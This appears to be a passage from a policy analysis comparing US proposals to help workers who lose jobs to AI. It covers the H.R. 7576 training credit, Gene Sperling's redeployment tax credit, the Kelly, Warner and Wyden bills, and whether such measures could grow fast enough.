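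The higher rate would still subsidize training that companies would provide anyway, since many already require staff to take a yearly course on spotting fraudulent emails. The package is also far from becoming law. According to the American Action Forum, it has four cosponsors and falls under the jurisdiction of seven House committees, including Ways and Means.

### A credit that companies would have to compete for

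The most generous proposal for employers comes from a newspaper column rather than a bill. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, proposed a "redeployment tax credit" in the Financial Times in June 2026, as AI Directory notes. The credit would reward companies for moving workers into new jobs when AI takes over their old ones.

According to Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers*, the credit could cover up to 75% of the cost of training or an apprenticeship, plus up to 50% of the worker's wages in the first year of the new job. Companies would have to apply, and the departments of the Treasury, Commerce and Labor would choose among them, giving priority to employers that applied jointly with their workers. A company that broke its promises to those workers would have to pay the money back.

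Suppose a company plans to lay off a clerk but instead pays for her to take an $8,000 course and moves her to a $50,000 job. The credit could be worth up to $31,000, compared with $2,400 under H.R. 7576 if the course qualified. At $31,000 per worker, $500 million would pay for about 16,000 workers.

Sperling included the competition to limit deadweight. The grants in Michigan and Portugal suggest this can work. Under his proposal, though, officials would have to judge whether a company would otherwise have laid someone off, and the company would have an incentive to exaggerate. Applying jointly with workers might not help much, because the workers would want the money too. It should help to enforce the promises afterwards, since workers will know if their employer breaks them.

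The repayment rule would deter some companies. A large bank can promise to keep 50 people for two years, but a firm with twelve staff may not know whether it will have enough customers next spring. Companies can also lay people off faster than officials could review applications.

In an earlier essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling acknowledges the "understandable fear" of paying for training that companies would have bought anyway, but he thinks policymakers should be more open to subsidizing on-the-job training. He also wants training to lead to a definite job, partly because workers are reluctant to spend time on training and pay for childcare when they doubt that a job will follow. The redeployment credit fits that goal better than H.R. 7576 does, because the new job is part of the application.

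### Money for workers

Most people who lose a job to AI will have no employer to claim a credit for them. Three Democratic senators have proposed bills that would help them more directly. The table draws on *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Roll Call, 2026) for Mark Kelly's bill, *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) for Warner's, and *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) for Ron Wyden's.

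| Bill | Source of money | Who would benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly, Arizona) | New taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits | Unemployed people, people in paid service jobs that lead to careers, small businesses | Introduced 24 September, no cosponsors the next day |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act (Warner, Virginia) | A charge linked to AI infrastructure | People who have lost jobs or may do so, recent graduates, employers that retain or move staff | Drafted in 2026, with no bill number or committee on the text |
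| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden, Oregon) | A tax on data centers, in a separate package | Unemployed people, including gig workers, and people who are retraining | Introduced 23 October, three cosponsors |

Kelly's bill would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the new taxes would repay over time. Its largest benefit for individuals would be unemployment payments of at least 75% of a worker's previous wages for 26 weeks. A clerk who had earned $800 a week would get at least $600 a week, or $15,600 over the full period. She could use the time to train as an electrician without an employer's permission. Higher benefits tend to make people take somewhat longer to find work, so part of the money would pay for longer job searches.

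Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, includes endorsements of the bill from Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Sperling, who praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals". But Kelly's office didn't immediately tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise, and the fund would depend on the taxed companies' profits and sales. If AI displaced a lot of workers while competition kept AI companies' profits low, the excess profits tax would bring in little just when people needed help. A tax on AI use would be a more reliable source of revenue, but it would fall on uses that help workers as well as uses that replace them.

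Warner's bill would impose a charge linked to AI infrastructure. It explicitly avoids taxing AI use, so a company would pay the same whether its data center helped nurses write notes or replaced call center staff. The money would go into a temporary fund, which the Labor Department could spend on training accounts for individuals, partnerships within an industry, and grants to employers that plan to keep or move their staff. To get a grant, an employer would have to consult its workers and report on what it did, and the government could recover misused money. These grants resemble Sperling's credit, except that an employer wouldn't need to owe any tax to benefit.

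A new board would advise on how to spend the fund, with a third of its appointed members from business, a third from labor, and a third from government and education. It would also assess whether training works, including training that employers provide. The bill sets aside $3 million for a study of gaps in labor market data and would help states record people's occupations and hours alongside their wages. Researchers could eventually use these records to find out whether people who took a course moved to a better job, which nothing in H.R. 7576 would make possible.

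Warner's bill also says that no worker would have to prove that AI caused her job loss. The government would decide whom to help first by looking at figures such as unemployment claims and hiring trends. (The draft also gives priority to workers exposed to "animation", which is presumably meant to be automation.)

Sperling explains why this matters with the example of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that supported people while they retrained, but only if they could prove that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Decisions often took so long that help came too late. The program was also unfair, because someone who lost the same job to a machine or a bankruptcy got far less. A program for people displaced by AI could likewise help a software developer who had made $130,000 and turn away a worker who had made $50,000 and lost her job for another reason. Recent graduates,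 whom Warner's bill lists among the people to help first, could not show that AI had kept them from finding a first job.

Wyden's bill partly avoids this problem. Its main benefits would go to unemployed people regardless of why they are out of work, and a new jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the normal system, such as gig workers. But it also includes "Transition Wages" for people who lost their jobs to technology, which would presumably require someone to establish that technology was the cause. Blake reports that this support could last up to 26 extra weeks, and cites a report that income support could continue for up to two years while people retrain.

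A separate package contains the new tax on data center operators that would help pay for these benefits. The package would also take away some of the operators' existing tax breaks, including certain research credits. Congress could pass the benefits without the tax and leave the government to borrow the money.

Of the three bills, Wyden's seems to have the most political support. Its cosponsors include Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. Wyden is also the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles tax credits, including Warner's. According to Shutt and Figueroa, Democrats will hold 53 Senate seats after the November elections, so Wyden will probably chair the committee from January. A chair who prefers unemployment benefits might not give much time to a credit for employers, although the two are compatible.

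Other proposals would go further. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and use the money to create jobs in construction and care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which had no cosponsors by late September, would have the government take a 50% stake in large AI companies and pay dividends to taxpayers. Neither proposal focuses on training, but both would compete with it for money and attention.

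### Could these measures grow fast enough?

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 review by the AI policy research organization GovAI, covers the six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aim to measure or address AI's effects on work. It includes H.R. 7576 but not Warner and Krishnamoorthi's credit, presumably because that credit covers training in general.

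The six bills mostly aim to collect better data or support training. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, for example, would make public companies report every quarter how AI had affected their layoffs, hiring and retraining. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve forecasts and make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Its cost would be $53.5 million over five years, based on the American Action Forum's figures, which is about a tenth of the low estimate for a single year of H.R. 7576. Reports on retraining could help fill the biggest gap in the H.R. 7576 estimate, which is how much AI training companies already provide.

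GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. A company that cuts staff after buying new software may also have lost a customer. GovAI also doubts whether pilot programs, grants and employer tax credits could expand quickly enough if AI affected jobs faster or more severely than earlier technologies did.

Under its current limit, the SKILL Act could support at most 200,000 students a year. At that rate, it would take 54 years to reach the 10.8 million workers who are highly exposed to AI and would probably struggle to find new jobs. Congress could raise the limit, but colleges would still need to find teachers. Warner's fund could spend only what Congress approved in its regular spending bills, so it might hold money that it had no authority to spend.

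H.R. 7576 has no limit and needs no new spending bill, so in principle it could grow as fast as employers bought courses. But the credit depends on people having jobs, so it would shrink as layoffs increased. A company that laid off a third of its staff would have a third fewer people to claim for. If the layoffs came during a recession, the company would probably also cut its training budget and owe less tax.

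By contrast, spending on unemployment benefits rises automatically as more people claim them. GovAI recommended strengthening unemployment insurance and designing policies that could adjust to the scale of AI's effects. Kelly and Wyden have both since proposed strengthening unemployment insurance. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) notes that many of the recent proposals still center on training programs.

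Wyden's bill would also automatically extend the maximum duration of benefits to 52 weeks, twice the usual limit, once unemployment reached 8.5%. This avoids one of the risks GovAI describes, committing a lot of money to a crisis that may never come. But the threshold is high enough that national unemployment has reached it only twice since the early 1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. If AI put a million office clerks out of work, the rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.
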